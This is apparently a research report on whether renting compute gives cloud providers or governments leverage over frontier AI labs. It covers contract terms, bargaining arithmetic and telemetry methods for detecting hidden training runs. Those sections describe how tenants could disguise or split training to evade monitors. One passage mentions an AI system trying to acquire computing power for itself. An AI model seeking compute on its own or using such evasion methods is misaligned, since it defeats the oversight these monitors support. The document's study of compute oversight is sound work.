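# Whether renting compute ever gave outsiders real leverage over frontier AI labs

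## Who rents compute to frontier labs, and what leverage would require

Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models among the best in the world. They depend on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power needed to train and run the models. Some labs belong to a large technology company and use its data centres. Others rent from general cloud companies such as Amazon or specialists such as CoreWeave. They often rent infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the provider supplies raw computing, storage and networking and the customer runs its own software on them.

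A provider of this kind can in principle monitor its customer and lock it out. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest customers among the labs, both reportedly want to invest in their own compute. Some people worry that the world will lose a check on the labs if they move to self-provisioning, which means owning or directly controlling the data centres and chips they use. That check is leverage, the power to change a lab's conduct by credibly threatening to withhold something it needs. Here the threat is a cutoff, in which the provider suspends or ends service because of what the customer does. The worry assumes that renting compute ever gave anyone this leverage.

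### The case for the provider as a check

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles that compute providers could play in regulating frontier AI. It starts from the problem that governments learn much of what happens inside frontier labs from the labs themselves, whose reports may not be reliable. A provider stands between labs and governments, much as a bank stands between its customers and the authorities that police money laundering.

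- As a securer, the provider protects the model, its training data and the lab's trade secrets from theft, with guards and locks as well as network defences.
- As a record keeper, it holds information on who the customer is and how much computing the customer uses. It already collects much of this in order to send bills.
- As a verifier, it checks what the customer has declared against what the machines did. A lab might declare that it trained several small models when it had trained one large one.
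- As an enforcer, it restricts or ends access for a customer that breaks the law or the provider's own terms of service. It can also take milder steps, such as stopping one job, reducing the number of chips or charging a fine.

If a law required labs to notify the government before any training run above a certain size, the compute provider could ask for proof of the notice before releasing the chips. During the run, the provider could compare the lab's usage with what the lab had declared and, if they did not match, refer the case to the regulator or halt the work.

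The strongest version of the worry about self-provisioning follows from this example. A lab that rents compute cannot edit its provider's billing records and does not control the provider's switches, so a false report to a regulator succeeds only if the provider fails to notice or keeps quiet. Heim and colleagues warn that when a lab owns its data centres, lab and provider are "essentially the same entity" and may have reason to collude, which weakens both verification and enforcement. Self-provisioning would also remove a possible check outside regulation. Heim and colleagues point out that a provider can write safety conditions into its terms of service and enforce them without waiting for a government, so an independent provider might restrain a lab even in a country whose legislature had done nothing.

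Heim and colleagues offer a conceptual model of what compute providers could do. Much of it would need new legal authority, and it is not evidence that any provider has restrained a frontier lab. They worry about collusion both when labs own their data centers and when labs have close financial ties to the companies they rent from. They name OpenAI with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon, because both partners profit when AI development goes faster. They would also apply the same rules to a company's internal computing, backed by whistleblower schemes or direct inspection. Their approach depends on whoever keeps the records and can cut off the compute being independent of the lab, and renting is an imperfect sign of that independence.

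### Who owns the chips

The most useful data on who supplies compute to frontier labs come from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading labs were using at the end of 2025. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a standard AI processor) that would match a lab's mixed fleet in rated speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) adds who owns the hardware, with changes up to September 2026. The table combines the two.

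| Lab | Compute in use, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents, median estimate) | Main owners of that compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon and Google; SpaceX and CoreWeave joined in 2026 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta, its parent |
| SpaceXAI (xAI) | 0.62 million | SpaceX, its parent |

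The quantities are rough. Google DeepMind's figure could be from about 1 million to 2.5 million, because Google does not publish how it divides its chips between the lab and its other businesses. The ownership column is more certain, since Epoch AI states that cloud partners own "virtually all" of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

The labs with rich parents also rent compute. Meta has signed deals to rent from Google, CoreWeave and Nebius, another specialist provider, and reportedly from Oracle. Google probably owns more AI compute than any other company and rents some to Anthropic, yet it also rents capacity from SpaceX, which supplies Anthropic too. Anthropic has added suppliers over time. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports from the company's October 2026 prospectus that it has three main cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft,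 besides its deals with SpaceX. Anthropic also plans to lease more data centre capacity directly. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* describes this as a way to rely less on cloud companies.

Cloud companies also sell the labs' models to their own customers, on machines that the labs may not control. Epoch AI estimates that this hosting used roughly a tenth of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Microsoft's hosting of OpenAI models may have needed up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet. A lab may be unable to switch these machines to research, so a provider that hosts its models controls both chips and part of the lab's access to customers.

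A lab that falls out with one compute supplier has few others to turn to. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. (Hyperscalers are the companies with the largest data centres.) Most of these companies also have other business with the labs that rent from them. Ramzanali (2025) observes in *How to Regulate the Cloud* that the parent companies of the three biggest clouds simultaneously supply, buy from, compete with and invest in the firms that rent from them. Anthropic has all four relationships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Forlini reports that each has made significant investments in it, buys its models and sells competing AI products. Anthropic warns prospective shareholders that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute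 needs" and could learn about its business from how it uses their machines.

These ties give a provider conflicting incentives. An investor loses money when a cutoff damages the tenant. A competitor may gain from that damage, so it has more reason to carry out a threat, but any demand it makes in the name of safety will also look like an attempt to slow a rival. Investment need not bring formal control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that one class of the company's shares, held primarily by "strategic business partners", carries no votes except where the law requires them. A partner holding such shares has to seek influence outside shareholder votes, and the supply of compute is an obvious source.

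### Whose leverage, and on what conditions

Whether a provider had leverage over a lab is a separate question from whether a government or the public could use that leverage through the provider. A provider could have a great deal of power over a lab and use all of it to get a higher price, a block of shares or an exclusive right to sell the lab's models, without making anyone safer. Conversely, a provider with no wish to interfere might still cut a lab off on a government's order. In what follows, "outsider" refers both to a provider acting for itself and to a government or campaign acting through the provider.

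Legal scholars have a theory for the second case. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, studied gatekeeper liability, which the law imposes on private parties "able to disrupt misconduct" by withholding their cooperation. Accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud raise the same question of when to hold a third party responsible. A data centre owner can also disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate, but the parallel is weaker on motive. Kraakman's gatekeeper is legally liable for letting the misconduct through, and a provider that faces no such liability lacks that reason to refuse.

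Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, describes a more active arrangement, in which regulators require large firms to police the companies they deal with. The firms must reserve a contractual right to inspect their business partners, and must pressure or punish any they find in violation. Van Loo thinks this could help regulators who are short of resources, but warns that a badly designed scheme gives a private company wide authority without accountability. That objection applies with some force to compute, because a cloud company that decided for itself which AI research was too dangerous to host would be making public policy, in some cases about its own competitors.

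For either kind of outsider, four things have to be true before renting gives leverage over a lab's conduct.

To have leverage over a lab's conduct, a compute provider must be able to see that conduct. A cloud company might notice that a lab has begun a very large training run on its servers, and it can make demands about the run. But it cannot tell whether the lab has kept a promise about testing the resulting model for dangerous abilities unless someone else informs it.

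**The provider has the right or the duty to act.** A right might come from the contract and a duty from a statute. The difference matters for the second question above because a provider may choose not to use a right, whereas the government can enforce a duty. If a provider stops service without a right or duty to do so, it breaches its contract and can expect a lawsuit.

**Leverage requires a provider willing to accept the consequences of cutting off a lab.** The provider would lose the rent, and its chips might sit idle until another tenant arrived. Other customers might also wonder whether they would be cut off next.

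**The lab cannot replace the capacity quickly.** Ramzanali lists high switching costs among the defects of the cloud market, because large datasets take a long time to move and providers charge fees for moving them out. That describes cloud customers in general, and a frontier lab may be better prepared than most. Anthropic says it has spent years on software that distributes its work among four families of chips and several clouds, partly to depend less on any one supplier. But even a lab with such software can't move its work if every other provider has already rented out its machines.

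*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) infers from Anthropic's revised filing that either side can end the SpaceX leases on 90 days' notice from early 2027, before the capacity meant to replace them arrives. Losing the leases might seriously hurt Anthropic in the spring of 2027, even if it could absorb the loss in 2028. This kind of leverage changes with construction schedules, so one provider may have it in a year when another does not.

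The threat works only if every condition holds. For example, perfect records don't help a provider that would never give up the rent.

### A bargaining test

The last two conditions are matters of degree, and a little arithmetic shows how they interact. Let *p* be the chance of a cutoff if the lab refuses a demand, *L* the lab's loss from a cutoff, and *C* the lab's cost of complying. A lab that weighs only expected costs gives way when

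*p* × *L* > *C*.

The provider makes a separate calculation. Let *G* be what it gains or avoids by carrying out the threat, and *K* what it loses. It goes through with the cutoff only when

*G* > *K*.

Suppose a lab rents a third of its compute from one provider, which threatens to cut it off unless it delays a new model by a month so that outside experts can test it. The delay would cost the lab $60 million in sales (*C*). A cutoff would leave it short of chips for half a year and cost it $900 million (*L*). The lab should accept the delay if it thinks the chance that the provider will follow through is higher than *C*/*L*, or about 7%. At a 10% chance, for example, the expected loss from refusing is $90 million, which is more than the delay would cost. Renting out compute looks so powerful from the outside because, when the potential loss is this large, a threat can work even if the lab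 thinks the provider probably won't carry it out.

The provider expects to earn $500 million from this tenant over the rest of the lease and could earn $350 million by renting the same chips to someone else, so a cutoff would cost it $150 million in rent. Its shares in the lab would also fall by $100 million, and it expects to lose another $50 million of business from nervous customers. *K* is therefore $300 million. The benefit, *G*, is avoiding perhaps $20 million of damage to its reputation if the untested model caused a scandal. Because *K* is much larger than *G*, the provider will not carry out the threat. A lab that can do the same calculation will put *p* close to zero, so the $900 million no longer matters.

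The two inequalities are thus connected. The lab's estimate of *p* is largely its estimate of whether *G* exceeds *K*, reduced further by any doubt that the provider can see the conduct or has the right to act on it. Small changes to the example produce quite different results:

- A regulator announces a $400 million fine for any provider that serves a lab which skips the tests. *G* rises to $420 million, the cutoff becomes believable, and the lab complies. The leverage in this case belongs to the government, which uses the provider to apply it.
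- The lab has spare chips elsewhere and can recover in two weeks, so *L* falls to $50 million. Even a certain cutoff now costs less than the delay, and the lab refuses.
- The provider threatens only to slow the lab's service. This would cost the lab $90 million and the provider $15 million, and would spare the provider the same $20 million of embarrassment. The provider has reason to act, and a lab that puts the chance at 90% faces an expected loss of $81 million. It gives way. A modest threat can succeed where a drastic one fails, because the provider can afford to carry it out.

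A chip shortage strengthens the provider's bargaining position against the lab. The provider can easily find another customer, which lowers *K*, and the lab struggles to find another provider, which raises *L*. A glut has the opposite effects. An outsider who wanted to use a provider against a lab would therefore do best during a shortage, although the provider would then have other uses for its bargaining power.

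In practice nobody can read these quantities off a balance sheet, and the parties have reasons to misstate them. In November 2026 unconfirmed posts claimed that Anthropic would not keep its SpaceX leases beyond the middle of 2027. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that the company would gladly take the compute back. His reply is consistent with a low *K*, but a landlord with a high *K* would have reason to say the same thing. *Anthropic要跑？* ("Is Anthropic about to leave?", 2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), supports the high-*K* reading. It argues that Musk is adding capacity far faster than he needs it and wants large tenants more than ever.

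The SpaceX leases also show why *p* should measure how much refusing a demand raises the chance of a cutoff. If a provider may end the lease for its own reasons, a lab that gives in to a safety demand could lose the capacity anyway. A provider that might leave at any moment therefore doesn't necessarily have leverage over the lab's conduct, even if the lab fears losing the compute.

The test leaves some things out. It assumes the lab is indifferent to risk, but a company facing ruin might give way at a much lower probability than the arithmetic suggests. A lab that believes it is in a close race might think a month's delay would cost it far more than the lost sales. And a provider with many customers might accept a loss on one of them to show the others that it keeps its word, and *G* would have to include that benefit.

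### What would count as evidence

The clearest proof of leverage would be a frontier lab that changed its safety conduct because a compute provider required it. Safety conduct includes how a lab tests its models, how it guards them against theft, and whether it delays or withholds a release. In a convincing case, the provider would demand something on one of these matters and attach a consequence to refusal, and the lab would make a change it would not otherwise have made. For example, a cloud company might send a letter making next quarter's chips conditional on an outside test, and the lab's board minutes might record a decision to postpone a launch and cite the letter. The letter would prove very little if the lab had announced the postponement a month before receiving it.

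Some weaker evidence helps answer parts of the question. When a lab gives up shares or exclusivity in return for chips, that shows its provider had bargaining power, but not whether anyone could have used that power to promote safety. When a provider cuts off a small website, that shows it can cut off customers and is sometimes willing to, but it loses far less business than it would by cutting off a frontier lab. When a provider obeys a government order, that is evidence on the second question, but only weak evidence of what the provider would have done on its own.

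Cutoffs are a poor measure of leverage, since a fully credible threat never has to be carried out. A lab may also drop a plan because it expects its compute provider to object, and leave no record of having done so. An absence of cutoffs could therefore mean either that providers had so much leverage that labs never tested it or that they had none. But if labs had been quietly deferring to providers on safety, one would expect to find contract terms about safety testing, provider staff whose job was to check, or a former employee who remembered the argument. Such pressure might also surface in a prospectus, since a company selling shares to the public must describe the risks it faces. The supplier risks that Forlini reports from Anthropic's prospectus are commercial: a cloud company might keep scarce chips for itself, or study its customer in order to compete with it.

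## What a provider can see and what it can switch off

When a lab rents a large cluster (linked machines that can work on one job), the provider learns a lot from the lab's use of it. Heim and colleagues read the privacy policies of large and small providers and held six interviews with commercial providers in 2023 and 2024. They found that providers already collect most of what they would need to estimate the size of a training run.

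| Information | Does the provider have it? | Could the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses, payment details, IP addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Only by changing how the work runs, which probably slows it |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers collect it | Only by changing how the work runs, which probably slows it |
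| Code, training data, settings of the training run | Usually not, by design | Does not arise |

Providers can easily identify a frontier lab, as Amazon can with Anthropic. False names matter mainly with customers who hide behind shell companies. The serious gap is in the bottom row. The provider normally cannot read a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or the results of its safety tests either, even though they are stored on the same machines.

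### From a bill to a training run

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that providers bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into a total number of operations, the multiplications and additions that the chips perform:

operations = number of chips × rated speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the rated speed that the chips actually reach. Heim and colleagues give the example of 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days (7.78 million seconds) at 34% utilisation, which they put at 10²⁶ operations. That implies a rated speed of about 6.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second:

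60,000 × (6.3 × 10¹⁴) × 0.34 × (7.78 × 10⁶) ≈ 10²⁶

The provider knows the exact number of chips and days, but it has to measure or guess utilisation. If it assumes 100%, it gets 2.9 × 10²⁶, so the bill alone gives an upper bound about three times the true figure. Measuring utilisation would make the estimate more accurate.

The total also covers everything the lab did with the chips, so it could represent one model trained with 10²⁶ operations or twenty models trained with 5 × 10²⁴ each. The law treats these cases differently. As Rahman (2026) notes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, the EU's AI Act imposes duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 regulates developers who train models with more than 10²⁶. The single large model is at ten times the EU threshold and right at California's, while each of the twenty smaller models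 is below both.

### What size leaves out

Rahman quotes Epoch AI's estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train and GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵. The cluster in the example could train GPT-4 in about 19 days and GPT-5 in about 59. Its owner would see a tenant use the same machines for about three times as long, but would not learn whether either model could help someone write malicious software, or whether OpenAI had checked.

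Researchers who favour thresholds on training size recommend them only for picking out models for closer scrutiny, such as evaluations (tests of what a model can do), as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) does. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), reporting compute reduces risk only if compute is a good proxy for risk. It is becoming a worse proxy, because a threshold on training size misses ability that developers draw out of a model after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how they do this by sampling many answers or letting the model reason for longer, sometimes at the cost of a small training run.

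### Telling training from inference

To divide up the total, a provider has to know which machines were training a model and which were running a finished one (inference). The two jobs load a chip differently. Both pass data forward through the model, but training then runs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and then updates the weights.

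Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether a cloud company could detect training without reading any customer data. Once a second, they took nine routine readings from each chip, including power draw, temperature and memory use. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of chip. They then disguised training in 20 ways, as a dishonest tenant might. The hardest disguises to detect were designed using knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. The improved version detected 43–87% of those when it had no earlier examples of that particular disguise. Disguises that spread training over several chips failed at least 99.6% of the time, partly because the chips exchange data in recognisable patterns. This favours the provider, since frontier training uses tens of thousands of chips,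 although the experiments used no more than eight.

The classifier also raised false alarms, misclassifying about 3% of other work as training. At that rate, a cloud company that checked 10,000 inference jobs a day would wrongly flag about 300 of them. Heim and colleagues thought even a 5% error rate might be too high, given the possible consequences of a false report to a regulator.

The readings are also useless if the tenant can forge them, as it might if it controls the software that collects them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that software by clamping a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. From five-second recordings they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, and the disguises they tried slowed training by 28–69%. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared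 AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe to record the work an operator had declared, then flagged anything that looked different. This caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds. But an operator can corrupt the reference recording. In one test, after 90 seconds of training was mixed into about half an hour of reference data, the monitor missed training that ran alongside inference and gave no sign that it had failed.

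A landlord that supplies only a building and electricity sees less detail. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied what it could learn from a whole site's power meter. Large training runs alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging data, so the site's power draw rises and falls in a regular pattern. The researchers had no measurements from a real facility, so they tested their method on simulated data, where it detected at least 96% of undisguised runs. Inference that runs in a regular cycle can also trigger a false detection.

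Newer training methods make training harder to distinguish from serving customers, even when nobody is hiding anything. In reinforcement learning, a model produces trial answers, receives scores for them and adjusts its weights. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the method, reports that producing the answers takes most of the time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour and Assuncao, 2026) adds that this step uses the same inference software as a deployed product. A machine generating trial answers may therefore look like one serving customers, which would lead its owner to undercount the training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation. A provider could still look at internet traffic, since a machine serving customers has to send its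 answers to them.

### When each provider sees only a part

If a lab splits a training run of 10²⁶ operations equally among four providers, each sees 2.5 × 10²⁵ and can't tell from its own bills that the full run is four times larger. The lab might use the providers one after another, moving the partly trained model from each to the next. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of computing as well as the total. A provider that hosts the 60,000 chips for only a month sees a third of the run, but it can tell that the lab has enough chips to finish the run in three months.

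Splitting a run into parts that proceed at the same time is harder to spot. The sites have to exchange updates, and a provider might notice the traffic, but newer methods need far less of it. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet with the sites synchronised only once every 38 minutes. The paper concludes that detection will be difficult unless providers share information. Rahman finds such splitting feasible even for very large models, though the cost rises steeply.

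Frontier labs have commercial reasons to use several compute providers, so each provider may see only part of a lab's computing even when the lab is hiding nothing. The providers also compete with each other, and Egan and Heim ask the US government for guidance on how antitrust law would treat them if they pooled what they know.

### Why providers do not look further

*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, describes how the largest cloud companies have limited what they can see of their customers' work. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer encryption and sell confidential computing, which processes data inside a sealed part of the hardware that the cloud company's staff cannot read. Amazon promises not to access customers' content without consent unless the law requires it, and Microsoft denies its staff access by default. A lab has an obvious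 reason to want such protection when its cloud provider sells competing models.

Lu then asks how much the US government could force providers to disclose. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but it generally doesn't protect information that people voluntarily give to a business. Courts have applied this rule to the phone numbers a person dials, and Lu expects them to treat chip counts and usage logs similarly. Encrypted content would probably stay protected. A cloud company can search its own systems for its own reasons, but if a statute makes it search customers' training data, a court may treat it as a government agent.

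The First Amendment limits what the government can make a company say. Lu thinks a duty to report plain facts, such as the date and size of a run, would probably survive a challenge. A duty to judge whether a model could serve malicious purposes would face closer scrutiny, and an order to write decryption tools would probably count as compelled speech. Apple made the compelled-speech argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock an iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way and the court never ruled on it.

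Much of this is a prediction, because courts have not decided whether encryption protects cloud data under the Fourth Amendment. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption cannot create such protection. The constitutional limits also restrain only governments, so a lab can still agree to let its cloud provider inspect its work. Confidential computing might even help by letting a lab prove that it ran a particular test without revealing anything else, though Heim and colleagues cautioned in 2024 that nobody had fully validated this in commercial use.

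### Would the provider notice first?

Suppose a new model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. The lab, or an outside evaluator or journalist with access to the model, would discover this by questioning it. The provider would see only chips running inference. If the lab skipped the test, the provider would probably not notice, because a few missing hours of testing hardly change a large cluster's usage. A provider that also sells the model to its own customers could test it, but so could any of those customers.

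Lu found no public indication that the leading cloud companies examine the content of models being trained on their machines. They may do more in private, but their own encryption would make that harder. Even with ordinary cloud services, a provider can learn what a customer is doing from outsiders, as Microsoft did when press reports revealed how an Israeli military unit was using its cloud.

Providers are better placed to detect problems that show up as unusual usage. A provider could be the first outsider to know of a secret training run. It might discover a theft of model weights before the lab did, since providers meter the data leaving a cluster and a thief has to copy the weights out. Egan and Heim also raise the possibility that an AI system might try to acquire computing power for itself. A provider could catch this by checking that each account belongs to a real legal entity. Detecting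 these problems is useful, but it has little to do with whether a lab tests its models properly or should delay a release.

### What a cutoff does

Heim and colleagues rate cutting off an account as highly feasible, because the provider controls the machines both physically and through its management software. A provider cannot currently cut off one particular model without seeing the customer's code or data. It can choose which machines to stop, but it may not know which model they are running.

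Ending an account locks the lab out of its machines and any data it stores with the provider. A provider can also keep the account open but reclaim some of the machines, leaving the lab with its files and a smaller cluster. This is hard to reverse once another tenant is using the reclaimed machines. If a site serves only one lab, the provider can disconnect its network or power without affecting other customers, but it then needs a new tenant for the whole site. If the lab owns the chips and leases only the building, the landlord can shut the chips down but cannot rent them to someone else.

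Egan and Heim see an advantage in renting out compute over selling chips, because a provider can restrict access at any stage, while a seller cannot take chips back. That power is greatest while a model is unfinished, because cutting off access stops the training run and the lab loses any progress it has not saved elsewhere.

A finished model is much harder to take away. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A 100-gigabit connection can copy that in under three minutes, so even an hour's warning would be enough. After a cutoff, a lab with a copy elsewhere still has the model, its staff, and any computing capacity it owns or rents from other companies. It might have to turn away most of its customers, but it could keep running the model on far fewer chips than it used for training.

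## What the contracts let a provider demand or end

A provider's contract with a lab mostly determines whether the provider may lawfully cut off the lab's compute. Few of these contracts are public. CoreWeave has filed partly redacted versions of two with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and filings by SpaceX and Anthropic describe the main terms of a third.

### Acceptable use and suspension clauses

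A small cloud customer usually accepts the provider's published terms unchanged, including an acceptable use policy that lists what customers may not do. CoreWeave's published terms for its ARENA service, for example, make the customer responsible for all activity under its accounts and forbid any use that breaks the law or CoreWeave's acceptable use policy.

A provider can respond to a breach in several ways. It can suspend service, which stops the machines for a while but leaves the contract in force. It can terminate the contract, normally after written notice and a "cure period" in which the customer may fix the breach. Or it can rely on an indemnity, which leaves the machines running but requires the customer to cover the provider's losses if somebody else sues over what the customer did.

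The prohibitions mostly address problems that web hosting companies face. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta adds several to those in the acceptable use policy. Meta may not upload material that is unlawful or "injurious", spread malicious code, infringe anyone's intellectual property or use the service to break the law. A lab that released a powerful model without testing it would not obviously breach any of these terms. CoreWeave could argue that the model's weights were injurious material, but that would stretch a word probably meant to cover things like viruses and libel.

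The ban on breaking the law could give a provider more leverage. If a statute required developers to test models before release, a developer that used rented machines to release an untested model would arguably breach its cloud contract too. The provider would not need its own safety policy, but it would have to learn of the breach and have a contract that let it respond.

### Two contracts with the same provider

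CoreWeave's contracts with Meta and OpenAI have a similar structure, so the differences between them show what a very large customer can negotiate. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which the two companies' chief executives signed in May 2025, leaves out many of the terms favoring the provider that Meta's contract keeps.

| | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| When may CoreWeave suspend service? | For emergency maintenance, network security, a government demand or unpaid bills | For a binding legal order, an outage both sides agreed to, events beyond its control or unpaid bills |
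| May it end the contract over acceptable use? | Yes, if the breach is material and Meta does not cure it | No |
| May it look at the customer's data? | To provide the service or obey the law, with further rights to investigate fraud and security risks | Only to obey the law, after written notice to OpenAI |
| What usage statistics may it collect? | Statistics on Meta's use of the service | Statistics on its own performance, including how much capacity is in use |
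| What happens if it ends the contract? | Meta owes the remaining fees, less whatever CoreWeave earns from the machines | CoreWeave keeps the service running for a transition period |

If CoreWeave learned that Meta's staff were using its machines to write malicious software, it could give written notice of a material breach. If Meta had not stopped by the end of the cure period, CoreWeave could terminate the contract, rent the machines to someone else and bill Meta for any shortfall in rent. Under these terms a cutoff would cost CoreWeave very little rent, which makes the threat more believable. But CoreWeave would have to collect the money from a customer it had just cut off, and Meta would be unlikely to sign another contract.

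CoreWeave has no such option if OpenAI does the same thing. It may not suspend the service, because a breach of the acceptable use policy is not among the permitted grounds. The contract also provides that "CoreWeave shall not have the right to terminate this Agreement" over such a breach or over unlawful use. Its only remedy is the indemnity. OpenAI would keep its access to the chips but would have to pay for third-party claims against CoreWeave, without the cap that limits most of the two companies' liability to each other.

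An earlier clause fits the same pattern. It requires OpenAI to comply with the acceptable use policy and several other documents, but leaves that policy off its list of documents whose material violation counts as a material breach of the contract.

OpenAI had a commercial reason to want these terms. CoreWeave (2025) put the total value of its deals with OpenAI at about $22.4 billion by September 2025. A customer that reserves so much capacity, and runs its own products on it, cannot easily let the provider shut off the machines over a vaguely worded policy. CoreWeave presumably gave up that right because it wanted the orders and did not expect to exercise it.

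The contract also restricts what CoreWeave can learn and repeat. CoreWeave has "no obligation (or right)" to examine OpenAI's data for legally regulated material, and it may not try to work out OpenAI's source code. It must keep confidential anything it observes that a reasonable person would understand to be confidential, and may disclose it only when the law requires. If its engineers noticed a very large undeclared training run, CoreWeave could hand over the records under a court order, but volunteering them to a regulator or a newspaper would risk breaching the contract unless another law protected the disclosure. Van Loo's model of private enforcement depends on large firms keeping a contractual right to inspect their partners, a right CoreWeave gave up in this contract.

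OpenAI must warn CoreWeave in writing if it expects to be unable to pay its fees at any point in the next four months. It must also try to report any security incident that affects CoreWeave's systems within 72 hours of learning of it. The public text of the contract does not require OpenAI to warn CoreWeave about a dangerous model.

Even a permitted termination would be slow. After either side ends the contract, for almost any reason, CoreWeave must keep supplying the service for a minimum period and give at least two weeks' notice of the final date. CoreWeave has redacted the length of that period, but OpenAI could use the time to look for other machines.

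#### The opening for governments

The OpenAI contract leaves only one realistic way to cut off service, which is through the state. CoreWeave may suspend service when a law enforcement order, subpoena or injunction expressly requires it to, or when a regulator with authority over CoreWeave makes a legally binding demand. An official's request would not meet either condition. On a plain reading, a binding demand from an agency that supervised AI labs but had no power over cloud companies would not meet them either. That agency would need a court injunction.

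CoreWeave must then tell OpenAI immediately, if the law allows, and help it reduce the problem. If the suspension follows a law enforcement order, CoreWeave must also cooperate with OpenAI's reasonable requests to challenge it. CoreWeave must keep the suspension as short as possible.

The payment terms limit what CoreWeave would lose by obeying a court order to suspend OpenAI's service. OpenAI normally stops paying for services it does not receive during a suspension, but it must keep paying if the suspension comes from a legal order that results solely from its own breach of the contract. The contract obliges OpenAI to follow all applicable laws, so if a court shut down its machines because it had broken a safety statute, OpenAI might still have to pay CoreWeave. In the terms of the bargaining test, CoreWeave's loss, *K*, would be small and its gain from obeying the court, *G*, would be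 large, but the leverage would belong to the government.

CoreWeave has redacted parts of the termination clause, and the confidential order forms override the main text where the two conflict. An order form could contain a safety condition. That seems unlikely in a contract written so carefully to prevent termination over misuse, but readers of the public version can't rule it out. Both contracts also come from a specialist provider with no rival frontier model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft might have kept stronger rights against the labs they invest in.

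### What the investors obtained

The best public evidence on those three companies comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. In January 2024 it ordered five companies to hand over information about three partnerships, and a year later its staff published their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). By then Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion.

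The FTC staff found that the cloud companies had received, to varying degrees, rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. A right of consultation means that the lab must hear its partner's view before making certain decisions. The lab can still reject that view, so the right matters mainly when the partner can retaliate. Board seats offer influence from inside the lab. Exclusivity binds the lab more tightly, because it limits where the lab can buy compute or sell its models. The most prominent example was Microsoft's position as OpenAI's exclusive supplier.

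The agreements also required the labs to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud. If a cloud company invests $4 billion and the lab promises to spend $3 billion of it on that company's machines, the investor gets most of its cash back as revenue and keeps its stake in the lab. The lab gets compute but has less money to spend with a competing provider.

These commitments mean the lab would lose more from a cutoff, and the FTC staff list contractual and technical switching costs among their concerns. The provider would also lose more, because it would forfeit the promised spending on top of the damage to its shares.

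Investment also gives a provider information that it would not get by only renting out compute. The FTC staff describe access to financial data, model performance, customer usage and intellectual property connected with the labs' most advanced models. Some agreements may allow engineers from one company to work inside the other, and the partners also plan chips together. An investor with those rights could learn much more about a new model than it could from electricity use or chip counts. The public terms of CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI permit nothing similar.

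The FTC staff worried that a cloud company might hurt competition by using a lab's secrets to build rival products or by denying compute to other developers. Their list of key terms includes no right to demand a safety test or delay a release. A partner with a board seat or a right of consultation could still raise safety concerns. The staff also anonymised or combined many details to protect trade secrets, so the public version could have left out a narrow safety term.

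Their evidence is also ageing, since the companies supplied documents only up to September 2024. The findings are the staff's, and the staff made no finding that anyone broke the law. Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), a law firm's analysis, calls the report's significance under the Trump administration uncertain.

### SpaceX's lease to Anthropic

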